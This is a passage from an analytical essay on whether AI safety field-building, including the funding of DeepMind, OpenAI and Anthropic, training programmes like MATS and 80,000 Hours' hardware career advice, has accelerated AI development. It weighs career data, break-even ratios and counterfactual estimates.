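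Most of Anthropic's early money came from effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, and from people close to them. Tallinn led the first round of $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round of $580 million a year later. His cryptocurrency business FTX, which later collapsed in a fraud, supplied about $500 million of that, or about 70% of the $704 million Anthropic raised in the two rounds.

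Ordinary investors would probably have given Anthropic less than it raised in its first round. Cohere, a language-model company founded by former Google researchers, raised about a third as much, $40 million, from venture capitalists in September 2021. But Google and Amazon were both investing in Anthropic by the end of 2023, so the period when only believers would offer such sums was again short.

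The usual defence of Anthropic is that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, which somebody has to build. The company made this argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), adding that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. This showed restraint, since a public release then could have made Anthropic famous, but Anthropic's existence still sped up a competitor.

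### How each company pushed the others

According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models to the public. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradual progress collapsed once consumers had embraced ChatGPT.

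Hassabis had hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers in a single team. This was conceivable for a while because DeepMind had a large lead and its founders took the danger seriously. In 2015 Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard its plans, and then helped start a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. Yudkowsky has also blamed OpenAI's launch for ending a fragile spirit of cooperation.

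The belief that the winner would take everything made cooperation harder. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified at the 2026 trial that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage", ABC News reported. Bostrom's book had argued similarly about superintelligence. Such an advantage gives people who trust the leader a reason to help it be careful, but Musk did not trust Google at all. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or lose.

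One company's existence does not always lead to more, because an established company can also try to keep newcomers out. In October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that the company should release a small free model that ran on ordinary computers, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Willison quoted the email after the trial made it public. But OpenAI also feared that another company would release a similar model first, so it planned to release its own sooner.

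Of the three ways a warning could speed up AI, fear of competitors is the best documented. It also depends least on a community writing about superintelligence, since Google was in the lead and would have frightened its competitors anyway. The warnings made Google's lead look like a threat to humanity as well as to other companies' profits, which is probably why Musk was willing to give money to a non-profit.

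### Would scaling have come anyway?

Legg told Patel that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities, but perhaps only a bit, because good ideas are often in the air and "would have happened before too long anyway". He has an obvious interest in believing this, but advances made outside DeepMind support his view. In 2012 a Toronto team showed the power of deep learning on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported that the errors of AI models fell predictably as they trained on more data.

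OpenAI's main contribution was to bet heavily on making language models bigger, a strategy usually called scaling. DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while, according to *Book review*. Model sizes give a rough measure of OpenAI's lead. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while a model Microsoft had announced three months earlier had 17 billion. The largest published models had grown from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion in the previous year, so a tenfold gap was equal to about a year of progress.

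The estimate of one year may be too low. The 1.5 billion parameter model was OpenAI's own GPT-2, and other companies may have scaled up faster because of it. Microsoft was already OpenAI's main investor. If nobody had been trying to keep up with OpenAI, the delay might have been several years. The guesses below about the other steps are no more certain.

| Event | What might have happened otherwise | Effect on the pace |
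|---|---|---|
| Thiel backs DeepMind (2010) | A smaller or later start, until AI became fashionable | Perhaps two years for one company, less for the field |
| Google buys DeepMind (2014) | A sale to Facebook, or a struggle to stay independent | Small |
| Musk and Altman found OpenAI (2015) | Its researchers work for Google, Facebook and universities | A year, possibly several |
| Amodei and others leave to start Anthropic (2021) | Most of them keep building large models at OpenAI | Small at first, larger as the company grew |
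| OpenAI releases ChatGPT (2022) | Anthropic or Google eventually releases a similar chatbot | Months, plus the effect of the investment that followed |

The effects can't be added up, because some of these events caused others. Companies that started later would also have partly caught up. If the price of computing halves every two years, a company that starts three years late can train the same model for about 35% of the cost, and may close much of the gap quickly. This is one reason some people think an early start was safer. In the same exchange about Yudkowsky, Altman said he preferred AGI to come soon and improve slowly. If AGI came later, when powerful chips were plentiful, it might improve too fast for anyone to respond. But AI companies' own spending has funded much of the growth in chip production, so a late starter might have had fewer chips available than this argument assumes.

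Knowing the danger may also have deterred fewer people than those who gave the warnings hoped. *Book review* quotes an exchange in which Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, why he was doing the research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Someone with that attitude would have kept working even if there had been no Singularity Summit.

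### Credit and blame

Asya Bergal works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2026, a commenter on one of her essays argued that, loosely speaking, all three companies were founded as a result of field-building ("capacity-building" in the essay and comments) by people worried about human extinction. The commenter wrote that such work has probably been strongly net negative so far if the foundings count, but that it wasn't clear they should count.

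Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this plausible but not obvious. He replied that if critics blame the movement for everything that followed from it, they must credit it just as broadly. When people want to know what to do about AI, they can now turn to a community that has worried about it for decades, visibly for altruistic reasons. Habryka thought this benefit might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

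Bergal mostly agreed with him. She thought a world without the movement would face the same risks more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully. She also doubted that slower progress would have given society much more time for improvements that help with catastrophic risks. Her job is to fund field-building, so she is not neutral, but her argument doesn't depend on her job.

Habryka's rule is fair for judging whether the movement should ever have existed. It is less helpful to someone deciding what to do next, who can keep some parts of the movement and drop others. Bostrom could have written his book, and the safety researchers their papers, even if Open Philanthropy had never given OpenAI any money, so the grants and investments should be judged separately. The attention the book drew is harder to separate, because Bostrom could not choose his readers, and Musk and Altman read it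 as well as the people who went into safety research.

Bergal's argument depends on what an extra year would have been worth. Someone who thinks safety researchers could do little before large language models existed will not much mind losing a year in the 2010s. But governments might also have used that year to build up expertise, or more safety researchers might have had time to train. People who think those things were possible and important will count even a one-year acceleration as a serious loss.

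A commenter in another discussion defended the foundings because they thought it much better for DeepMind and OpenAI to lead than for AGI to come from the finance industry or from purely commercial organisations such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. But Google owns DeepMind, and Microsoft became OpenAI's largest backer within four years of its founding. If the founders' concern still makes a difference, it has to do so under the same commercial pressures they meant to avoid.

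### Mechanize

Bergal also thinks that field-building will speed AI up much less in future, because so much money and interest now come from people unconcerned about catastrophe. A case from 2025 supports her view of the effect's size but suggests that field-building still speeds AI up. In April of that year, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces for training AI models on office tasks and programming. All three founders had worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI and has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. Besiroglu and Erdil also wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, the source of the equation used earlier to estimate how much extra researchers speed up progress.

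Habryka wrote that the announcement seemed to roughly confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding into capabilities work. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI. He respected the founders' earlier research but was saddened by the company. He expected the automation of most jobs to be a huge loss for most people.

The founders don't accept that their work is harmful. Besiroglu said that full automation could bring vast abundance and much higher living standards. In a later essay, the company turned the replaceability argument into a reason to go faster. It argued that full automation is inevitable, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

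Unlike Altman and Musk in 2015, the Mechanize founders did not set out to build a dangerous technology safely before someone else built it badly. Besiroglu and Erdil had said in 2025 they expected AGI to be about 30 years away. They had become experts on the economics of AI at Epoch, which safety-minded donors supported, but they did not come to share the donors' fears. A donor could reasonably have expected most of Epoch's staff to remain researchers, and most did. Mechanize is a small company with several competitors, so by itself it has probably had little effect on the pace of AI.

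In the discussion under Bergal's essay, Habryka suggested a rough test: whether a programme sends people to places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or become more powerful themselves. He prefers work that helps other people understand what is happening. His test would have predicted trouble in cases like these, though probably not in all of them. Investing in Anthropic fails it, even though the founders were sincere, but Epoch would probably have passed because publishing data helps people understand AI.

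### The calls to slow down

In 2026, people inside the companies began asking for a slower pace, which is the best evidence that the founders' concern still matters. Hassabis complained in June of a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI companies and called for smart, quick regulation, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In July, employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Musk, who had spent the spring in court against Altman, wrote that "Dario is right".

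Executives with no history of worrying about AGI might have made these statements later or not at all. It must help that the heads of competing companies already accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous. The employees' letter also depended on the companies having hired people who care about the risk. These are real benefits of the movement, and they would not show up in a count of the researchers it sent into capabilities work.

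Earlier attempts to turn concern about AI into restraint have a poor record. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists a series of failed experiments in governance, including OpenAI's non-profit board and a review panel for DeepMind's health work. Amodei's proposal could also fail. The only part Anthropic committed to on its own was the use of outside evaluators, who can inspect a company's work without slowing it down. Coordinating the pace of development requires competitors to agree, and given their history, each company has good reason to doubt the others' promises.

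Founders who worry about safety can also leave. In August 2026 Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). His successors may care about safety as much as he does, but a company's investors and customers have little reason to insist that they do.

A slowdown now could still make up for some of the time lost earlier, because a month's delay allows more safety work when more people are doing it. Suppose twenty times as many people work on AI safety as in 2015. With the exponent of 0.5 used earlier, they make about four and a half times as much progress in a month, so a three-month slowdown would allow as much progress as about 13 months of delay in 2015. They can also study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. On those assumptions, a few months' delay could make up for the loss if OpenAI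 brought scaling forward by one year, but not by five. The companies would have to slow capabilities work while safety research continued at full speed, which they had not agreed to do by early October 2026.

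## Training programmes for AI safety researchers, and where their graduates work

Most people who enter AI through the safety movement take jobs at organisations that others founded, and many go through a training programme first. These programmes raise Aird's worry most clearly.

The best-known programme is MATS, which pairs people who want to do safety research with experienced mentors, some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the announcement of its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 446 fellows had taken part over four years. A fellowship lasts 12 weeks and includes a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing power, and free housing and meals. About three-quarters of fellows then stay for another 6 to 12 months.

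Much of the money for such programmes comes from Coefficient Giving's field-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). That sum also covers conferences, university groups and career advice.

### Skills that a capabilities team would also pay for

BlueDot Impact runs online courses where small groups discuss readings about why AI might be dangerous and what people could do about it. Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, ran a bootcamp called MLAB in 2022, where programmers spent about three weeks building and training modern AI models from scratch. ARENA, a later bootcamp in London, built on MLAB's exercises and added more material aimed at safety research. MATS fellows learn mostly by doing a research project under a mentor.

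| What people learn | Where | Would a capabilities team pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about the dangers of AI and proposed remedies | BlueDot | Hardly |
| Building and training a language model | MLAB, ARENA | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) | MLAB, ARENA | Yes, since companies use it to make models better at tasks |
| Interpretability (working out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers) | ARENA, MATS | Partly: the findings mostly serve safety, but the experimental skill carries over |
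| Testing models for dangerous abilities | ARENA, MATS | Partly: a test of useful abilities needs much the same skills |
| Taking a research project from an idea to a paper | MATS | Yes |

BlueDot is probably the largest of the four programmes. It has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that is a weak source because it is machine-written. If that figure is roughly right, the programme with the most graduates mainly teaches what is least useful to a capabilities team.

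MATS also selects people who already have marketable skills. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, according to an analysis of its selection process. For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Machine-learning and software engineering together made up 28% of the total. The application form asked about motivation, and the scoring formula lowered the research score of people whose experience was far from the mentors' work, but the formula had no separate term for concern about the risks of AI.

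Safety organisations need these skills too, so the overlap is hard to avoid. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what new staff lacked. A common answer was the ability to find their way around a large existing codebase, which both frontier labs and safety organisations consider essential. The report on the interviews suggests giving fellows practice at this, which would help them get safety jobs but also make them equally attractive to capabilities teams at frontier labs.

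### Evidence that programmes change careers

The benefits and risks of these programmes depend largely on whether they influence people's careers. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%).

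She acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when several of today's programmes were new or very small. Only six people named MATS, seven named Redwood's bootcamps and five named the online course that BlueDot runs, so the survey gives much stronger evidence for the influence of university groups and career advice than for that of technical training.

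The choice of respondents matters even more for assessing harm. Employees of AI companies took part, but the survey was aimed at people doing valuable work on catastrophic risks, so it would mostly have missed anyone who took a safety course and then joined a capabilities team. A survey like this can show that field-building brings people into safety research, but not how many it leads into capabilities work.

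Individual stories, which Bergal says she picked herself, give some idea of what people would have done otherwise. Neel Nanda told her that he had expected to go into finance. A university group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed his mind. He became an additional safety researcher and now works for a frontier lab, studying interpretability at Google DeepMind. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist if he had not done MATS.

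The clearest account of someone going from safety training to capabilities research appears in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay by Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS. One commenter had helped with recruiting at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) from 2018 to 2020. The participant this recruiter most obviously influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI, and was still doing it years afterwards. The recruiter guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm overall.

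### Where the graduates work

That participant was one person. For the usual outcome there are surveys by MATS, estimates by its staff, and a review of LinkedIn profiles, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

| Figures | Who they cover | In safety | In capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 graduates of its first four programmes | 78% | 1.4% |
| Kidd, 2025 | All MATS graduates | 80% | About 2%, at frontier labs only |
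| Ratio quoted in 2026 | All MATS graduates | About 80% | About 10% |
| Clay | 647 fellows from nine programmes | About 80% | 4.5% at frontier labs outside safety teams |

The 1.4% in the 2024 survey is one person. Fewer than half of the graduates replied, and those who had left safety research had less reason to reply. MATS later disclosed that two more graduates had ticked the capabilities box after the cut-off, which would raise the share to about 4%. Of the three, two worked on pretraining (training a model on a very large amount of text) at Anthropic, and one of these also worked on alignment. The third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to make AI safer, so the box people ticked didn't always match their work. The 78% also includes 29% who were researching independently, some of whom presumably had no job.

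The 10% comes from a comment under Bergal's essay. The commenter, whose phrase "our alumni" shows that they belonged to MATS, put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among those alumni at 8 to 1. Since 80% work in safety, that means 10% work in capabilities. Both this figure and Kidd's 2% can be right if most of the capabilities workers outside Kidd's 2% are at smaller companies or universities, where they would have less effect on the most powerful models. But neither figure comes with a definition of capabilities work, and the boundary is vague enough to account for much of the gap.

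Clay's review covers more people, and he doesn't work for MATS. But he could only include fellows who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and some were still doing the fellowship, which would make the share in safety look higher. He extracted the data with AI tools and used his own judgement, not a formal definition, to decide who worked in safety. He describes the 80% as a rough indication. The 4.5%, about 30 people, leaves out members of safety teams but could include a frontier lab's lawyers and policy staff. It also leaves out people doing capabilities work at other companies.

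Four of Clay's nine programmes train people mainly for policy or journalism, and their graduates are unlikely to build models. If all 30 came from the other five, the share among those five would be about 7%.

All of these figures also describe a single moment. Suppose a cohort began with 96 people in safety research and 12 in capabilities, and each year 3% of the safety researchers moved to capabilities work and nobody moved back. After ten years, 71 would be in safety and 37 in capabilities, so a ratio of 8 to 1 would have become less than 2 to 1. Kidd acknowledges that a company can also change while its staff stay. OpenAI had a good reputation among safety researchers when the workshop participant joined, and Kidd accepts that some of the companies his graduates join now may lose theirs.

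### The break-even ratio

Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does compared with the good a safety researcher does. The break-even ratio is the number of extra capabilities researchers whose harm would cancel the good done by one extra safety researcher. If it is *b*, then a programme that adds *S* people to safety research and *C* people to capabilities research does more good than harm when

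$$b \times S > C$$

A MATS cohort now has about 120 fellows. If 80% go into safety and 10% into capabilities, that is 96 and 12 people. The cohort does net harm only if *b* is below 12/96, or one-eighth, meaning that one capabilities entrant does more harm than eight safety entrants do good. The result changes considerably under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the 120 fellows | Added to safety | Added to capabilities | Net harm if *b* is below |
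|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts | 96 | 12 | 0.13 |
| Without MATS, 60 would be in safety and 3 in capabilities | 36 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Without MATS, 90 would be in safety and 2 in capabilities | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Without MATS, 50 would be in safety and 40 in capabilities | 46 | 28 fewer | No value |
| Everyone counts, and safety staff at companies do half capabilities work | 83 | 25 | 0.30 |
| Everyone counts, and safety staff at companies do only capabilities work | 70 | 38 | 0.54 |

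The middle three rows count only extra entrants, and they range from a programme that is barely worth the risk to one that takes people away from capabilities research. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows what the fellows would have done otherwise. Clay says several programme leads very much want to find out.

In a 2023 post, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, MATS argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since they were mainly graduate students in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. This is a good reason to think that MATS creates few extra capabilities researchers. But the same post says that most applicants came from the AI safety community, and many of those would have tried to do safety research anyway. Kidd has said that without MATS, junior researchers would realistically apply for grants and move to a research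 hub in the hope of finding a mentor. If so, MATS mainly helps people who had already chosen safety research to start sooner and do it better. That is valuable, but 96 is then much too high as a count of extra safety researchers.

MATS could narrow the range by following up the people it nearly accepted. About 600 applicants reached the last stage of selection in 2026, and roughly 480 of them did not receive an offer. If half of those 480 are doing safety research in two years and hardly any are doing capabilities research, the second row is roughly right. Some will join similar programmes, so comparing them with MATS graduates would still understate the effect of training as a whole.

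The last two rows cover safety jobs at companies. Kidd estimates that 22% of graduates do safety work for a for-profit company, or about 26 people in a cohort of 120. Some work at small firms that sell safety tools and others at frontier labs, but the table counts them all as frontier lab staff. Their work may make models more useful as well as safer, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Counting all of it as capabilities work is surely too harsh, but even then the ratio stays close to 2 to 1.

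MATS has defended much higher values of *b* than any in the table. In 2023 it estimated that one more median fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 median capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation", and partly because safety research had more easy problems left. The MATS commenter of 2026 thought the number was probably closer to 100, though 10 was not crazy. At *b* = 5, a cohort would do 40 times as much good as harm in the first row of the table, and 3 times as much in the third.

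A value of 100 for *b* matches the earlier square-root calculation only because that calculation compared a field of 1,000 people with the 100,000 who might work on AI in general. If only a few thousand people affect the pace of the most powerful models, *b* is in single figures.

The word "median" also makes the comparison kinder to MATS. A programme that accepts about one applicant in twenty does not produce median researchers, and the graduates working on pretraining at Anthropic were not doing pointless image generation. If one of them matters as much as ten median capabilities researchers, then the 2023 range of 5 to 10 falls to between 0.5 and 1. That is still comfortable in the first two rows, but in the third row the programme does net harm. (The safety researchers may be better than the median too, which would push the number back up.)

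### One exceptional founder

Averages can also hide a single person who matters more than everyone else. About 10% of MATS graduates have co-founded a company or research group, and none of the six that MATS names in its 2026 announcement is a frontier lab. That is only slightly reassuring, because if each graduate had a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding a frontier lab, there would still be a 64% chance of seeing none among 446.

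Suppose a graduate did found one, and it brought ten years of AI progress forward by one year, which is about the lower end of the guess for OpenAI in the previous section. In a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers, this would have the same effect as adding about 2,300 people for the whole decade. With *b* = 10, the 446 fellows together do as much good as about 3,500 capabilities researchers do harm, so the founder would cancel roughly two-thirds of that good. If only 36 in every 96 safety graduates are extra, as in the second row, the founder would do more harm than the whole programme does good.

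A founder can also be exceptionally good for safety, and Hobbhahn may be an example. Kidd counts about 150 organisations that promote AI safety and only two start-ups from the movement that sell training material to AI companies, Mechanize and Calaveras. He thinks a new start-up would struggle to do much damage unless it became a frontier lab or a toxic advocacy group, because the whole economy is already pushing AI forward. Habryka expects many more companies like Mechanize within a year or two, because selling simulated tasks to AI companies has only recently become very profitable.

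Another commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* pointed out that start-up investors can back reckless founders because they can't lose more than they put in. A charity that cares about the whole world has no such limit on its losses. MATS should therefore be more careful about which founders it encourages than about which fellows it admits, although at present founders mostly select themselves. Kidd says he did little more than give a short talk in each programme and invite interested people to speak to him.

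### A better ratio can still bring the danger sooner

Some defenders of training programmes argue that because safety is the smaller field, adding people to both safety and capabilities improves the balance, and they don't use a break-even ratio. A commenter under Bergal's essay illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought it was very pessimistic to assume that half of all fellows would go into capabilities.

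In that example the argument mostly works. With an exponent of 0.5, capabilities research goes about 2.5% faster, so ten years of progress arrive 88 days sooner. Safety research goes 22% faster, so safety researchers still get about 20% more done before the earlier deadline.

But improving the ratio is a very easy test to pass. With those two fields, a programme only has to send more than one graduate in eleven into safety. A programme that sent 5,000 people into capabilities and 600 into safety would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 9.4:1. It would also bring ten years of AI progress forward by 22 months, and safety researchers would have done only 3% more work by the time that progress arrived.

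Those 22 months matter because much of the protection against dangerous AI comes from legislatures, courts and international negotiators. They need time, and training more safety researchers hardly speeds them up. Some research can't go much faster either, because each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. If the exponent for safety research were below about 0.06, even the commenter's 500 extra safety researchers would not make up for the 88 lost days. MATS said in 2023 that slower, step-by-step research would be wiser if there were plenty of time, but it chose rapid growth because it expected powerful AI fairly soon.

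Another commenter objected that a head count treats all safety research alike. Work that makes today's models more reliable lets companies deploy stronger ones sooner, and it may do little to help control a system far more intelligent than people. On that view, some of the 500 safety recruits should be counted on the other side of the ratio.

### What MATS does to reduce the risk

In 2023 MATS described three precautions. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and through job boards, forums and chat groups for people already interested in AI safety. It paid much less than its typical fellow could earn as an intern in industry, though substantially more than a comparable academic salary. Unlike Redwood's bootcamp, it expected applicants to know as much about AI safety as someone who had taken the introductory course BlueDot now runs.

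MATS uses all these precautions to try to select for motivation, since it can't stop anyone from changing jobs later. The choice of advertising channels is the most convincing precaution, because it makes people who just want a career in AI less likely to hear about the programme. It is also the hardest to maintain as the programme grows. For its summer 2023 programme, MATS had begun to advertise on Twitter and through a popular science presenter's YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected this to bring in somewhat weaker applicants, but had not yet seen a large number of them.

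Low pay deters people who want money now, but not people who see a fellowship as a step towards a highly paid job. In the 2024 survey, 30% of graduates said they would have come without a stipend. Many of them were surely idealistic, but others may have been thinking of their CVs. When MATS surveyed its graduates again in 2025, 30 people said the programme had strengthened their CV, almost as many as the 32 who said it had improved their skills. A stronger CV can also help graduates get jobs on capabilities teams.

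The required reading shows whether applicants know the arguments, but not whether they believe them. Habryka claimed in the discussion of Kidd's essay that half of recent fellows finished the programme unable to really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said that this was wrong in his experience, but agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier, which he thinks is an improvement. Someone who had taken part in both an early and a recent cohort wrote that most recent fellows were very concerned about the danger, though some seemed never to have thought much about it.

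Growth alone could explain such a change. People who had cared about AI safety for years applied as soon as MATS opened, and each later cohort has had to draw more on people who had not. Meanwhile, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to about 4% in summer 2025. Stronger competition picks better researchers, but not necessarily more committed ones if it mostly measures technical skill. The former fellow suggested a short test, taken without internet access, on questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. The test would be cheap to run, but a good student with no interest in safety could pass it after a weekend's reading.

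### Where the incentives lead

Habryka would consider what happens to people after a programme as well as who gets in. In a comment on Bergal's essay, he suggested that a programme is likely to do harm if it leads people to jobs where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI, and likely to do good if it leads them to jobs where they are rewarded for helping others understand AI.

BlueDot's reading courses do fairly well on this test, because they mainly explain the problem and don't place people in particular jobs. A bootcamp like ARENA is harder to classify, because it teaches skills that are useful for research into how models behave, but frontier labs pay the most for those skills.

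Most of the MATS graduates in Clay's review who work in safety are at non-profit organisations, where staff don't earn bonuses for making models more powerful. But many of the programme's mentors work at frontier labs, and in 2024 MATS took fellows to DeepMind's London offices, where they could pitch projects to its safety researchers. Habryka argues that these ties affect the programme itself, because the employers with the most money want people who are good at machine learning, and their jobs attract the most applicants. A programme that judges itself by its placements and its mentors' ratings will therefore gradually become better at supplying those employers.

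Kidd agrees that more and more of his mentors care mainly about research skill, but considers this an advantage. He tries to balance it by choosing some mentors with unusual views and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest. Another commenter asked more bluntly why scarce charitable money should pay to recruit and train staff for some of the richest companies in the world. The usual answer is that companies would hire fewer safety researchers, or worse ones, if nobody trained them. That is plausible for safety teams, but by the same reasoning a charity shouldn't train people for other teams.

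The test is useful because a count of this year's jobs doesn't show what people will feel pressure to do next year. But it can't distinguish a good safety team from a bad one at the same company. Someone who stops a frontier lab from releasing a dangerous model may do more good than ten people at a non-profit, even though almost every incentive at the lab favours release. The test is probably better for choosing between programmes than for judging individual graduates. A funder could apply it by paying for placements in government or at independent testing organisations, and leaving frontier labs to pay for their own.

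### When AI systems do more of the research

All of these calculations treat a trained person as equally valuable whenever they start work. A commenter on Bergal's essay expected AI to surpass the best human experts in 2028. The commenter thought that perhaps half of the people who began studying AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and so field-builders should already be spending less on beginners. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, become useful within a year of getting involved, so she would cut back only on programmes for much younger people.

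The hiring managers MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They said experienced engineers get far more out of AI tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while beginners often accept bad code that someone then has to rewrite. The managers also expected judgement about which research is worth doing to become more valuable, though a three-week bootcamp can't teach much of it.

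As AI automates junior research work, an ordinary graduate becomes less valuable to both safety research and capabilities teams. The effect on the break-even ratio depends on which side automates first. Frontier labs have the best models and by far the most computing power, so they could probably replace a junior researcher more easily than a small non-profit could. In that case, the harm done by an extra ordinary graduate in capabilities work would shrink faster than the good done by one in safety research. The opposite could be true of the best graduates, because someone with excellent judgement and thousands of AI agents to direct would get far more done at a frontier lab than anywhere else.

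Another commenter under Bergal's essay thought that the argument gave too much weight to research, and that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand what is happening and what they could do about it. If so, programmes could train more people for policy, journalism and communication. MATS's interviewees said that good candidates for government work need to know how agencies and legislatures operate, and to be able to explain technical matters to people who disagree with them. Capabilities teams have little use for either skill, so teaching them would carry much less of the risk that Aird described.

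## Career advice that sends people into AI hardware

Aird's first example of a risky area was "some AI hardware things". Most AI safety training teaches people to work with models, but a few people who worry about AI study the chips that models run on, partly because the careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends it. They may need to spend several years at a chip company, where their job may be to make AI chips better, before a government or think tank can use their expertise.

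### Why AI safety needs people who understand chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and compute governance means regulating AI development by controlling the chips and data centres that provide it. Lennart Heim, who researches the subject, explains its appeal in *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that several people can't use at once, and the advanced ones come from a few suppliers.

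Governments need chip experts to write rules that work. When the United States first restricted chip exports in October 2022, it set a performance threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, had a new chip for Chinese customers within months. It used the same underlying design, with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. A chip designer might well have spotted this loophole before the rules came out.

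Forecasters need hardware experts too, because AI progress depends partly on how quickly computing gets cheaper. A researcher commenting on a 2021 forum post about hardware careers pointed out that the best public forecast at the time relied on the sale prices of chips. Those prices include the seller's profit but leave out electricity, networking and buildings, so they may be a poor guide to what a company like Google pays. The researcher had struggled to get enough time with hardware experts.

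Engineers could also build chips that report or limit their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location, which would help enforce export rules, and encrypted connections that could limit how many chips someone links together. A call for research proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, adds that a chip should reveal which country it is in but keep its exact location private. Such a chip is difficult to design because its owner has physical access to it and can try to tamper with it.

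### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, a career review by Erich Grunewald, says that working in AI hardware may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact. Grunewald is very enthusiastic about people with hardware expertise moving into AI policy. He suggests that people with a relevant degree but no experience consider jobs in industry, where they would probably get the most useful experience at companies like NVIDIA. He is unsure whether people with neither should focus on hardware.

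Aird's worry applies mainly to the advice for graduates, because a graduate who joins NVIDIA may speed up chip development. An engineer who leaves NVIDIA for a think tank slows development slightly, at least until the company finds a replacement.

Grunewald himself warns that hardware work could accelerate AI by making chips cheaper or more effective, and that people may find industry jobs more appealing than lower-paid work in policy or research, even if the industry jobs do harm. He suggests that they save more than usual, give away earnings above some threshold, and stay in a community that helps them live up to their values.

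These precautions may not be enough. In its filing for the 2026 fiscal year, NVIDIA reported staff turnover of only 3.7%. If new engineers left at that rate, 83% would remain after five years and 69% after ten. People who join planning to leave will presumably do so more often, but their plan would be unusual at NVIDIA.

Pay is an obvious reason for engineers to stay in the chip industry. Uppsala University (2026) puts the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chip engineers may earn less, but 80,000 Hours says the pay gap between policy and technical jobs at frontier AI companies widens with seniority. If the chip industry is similar, governments would have to pay more to recruit engineers just as their experience becomes useful.

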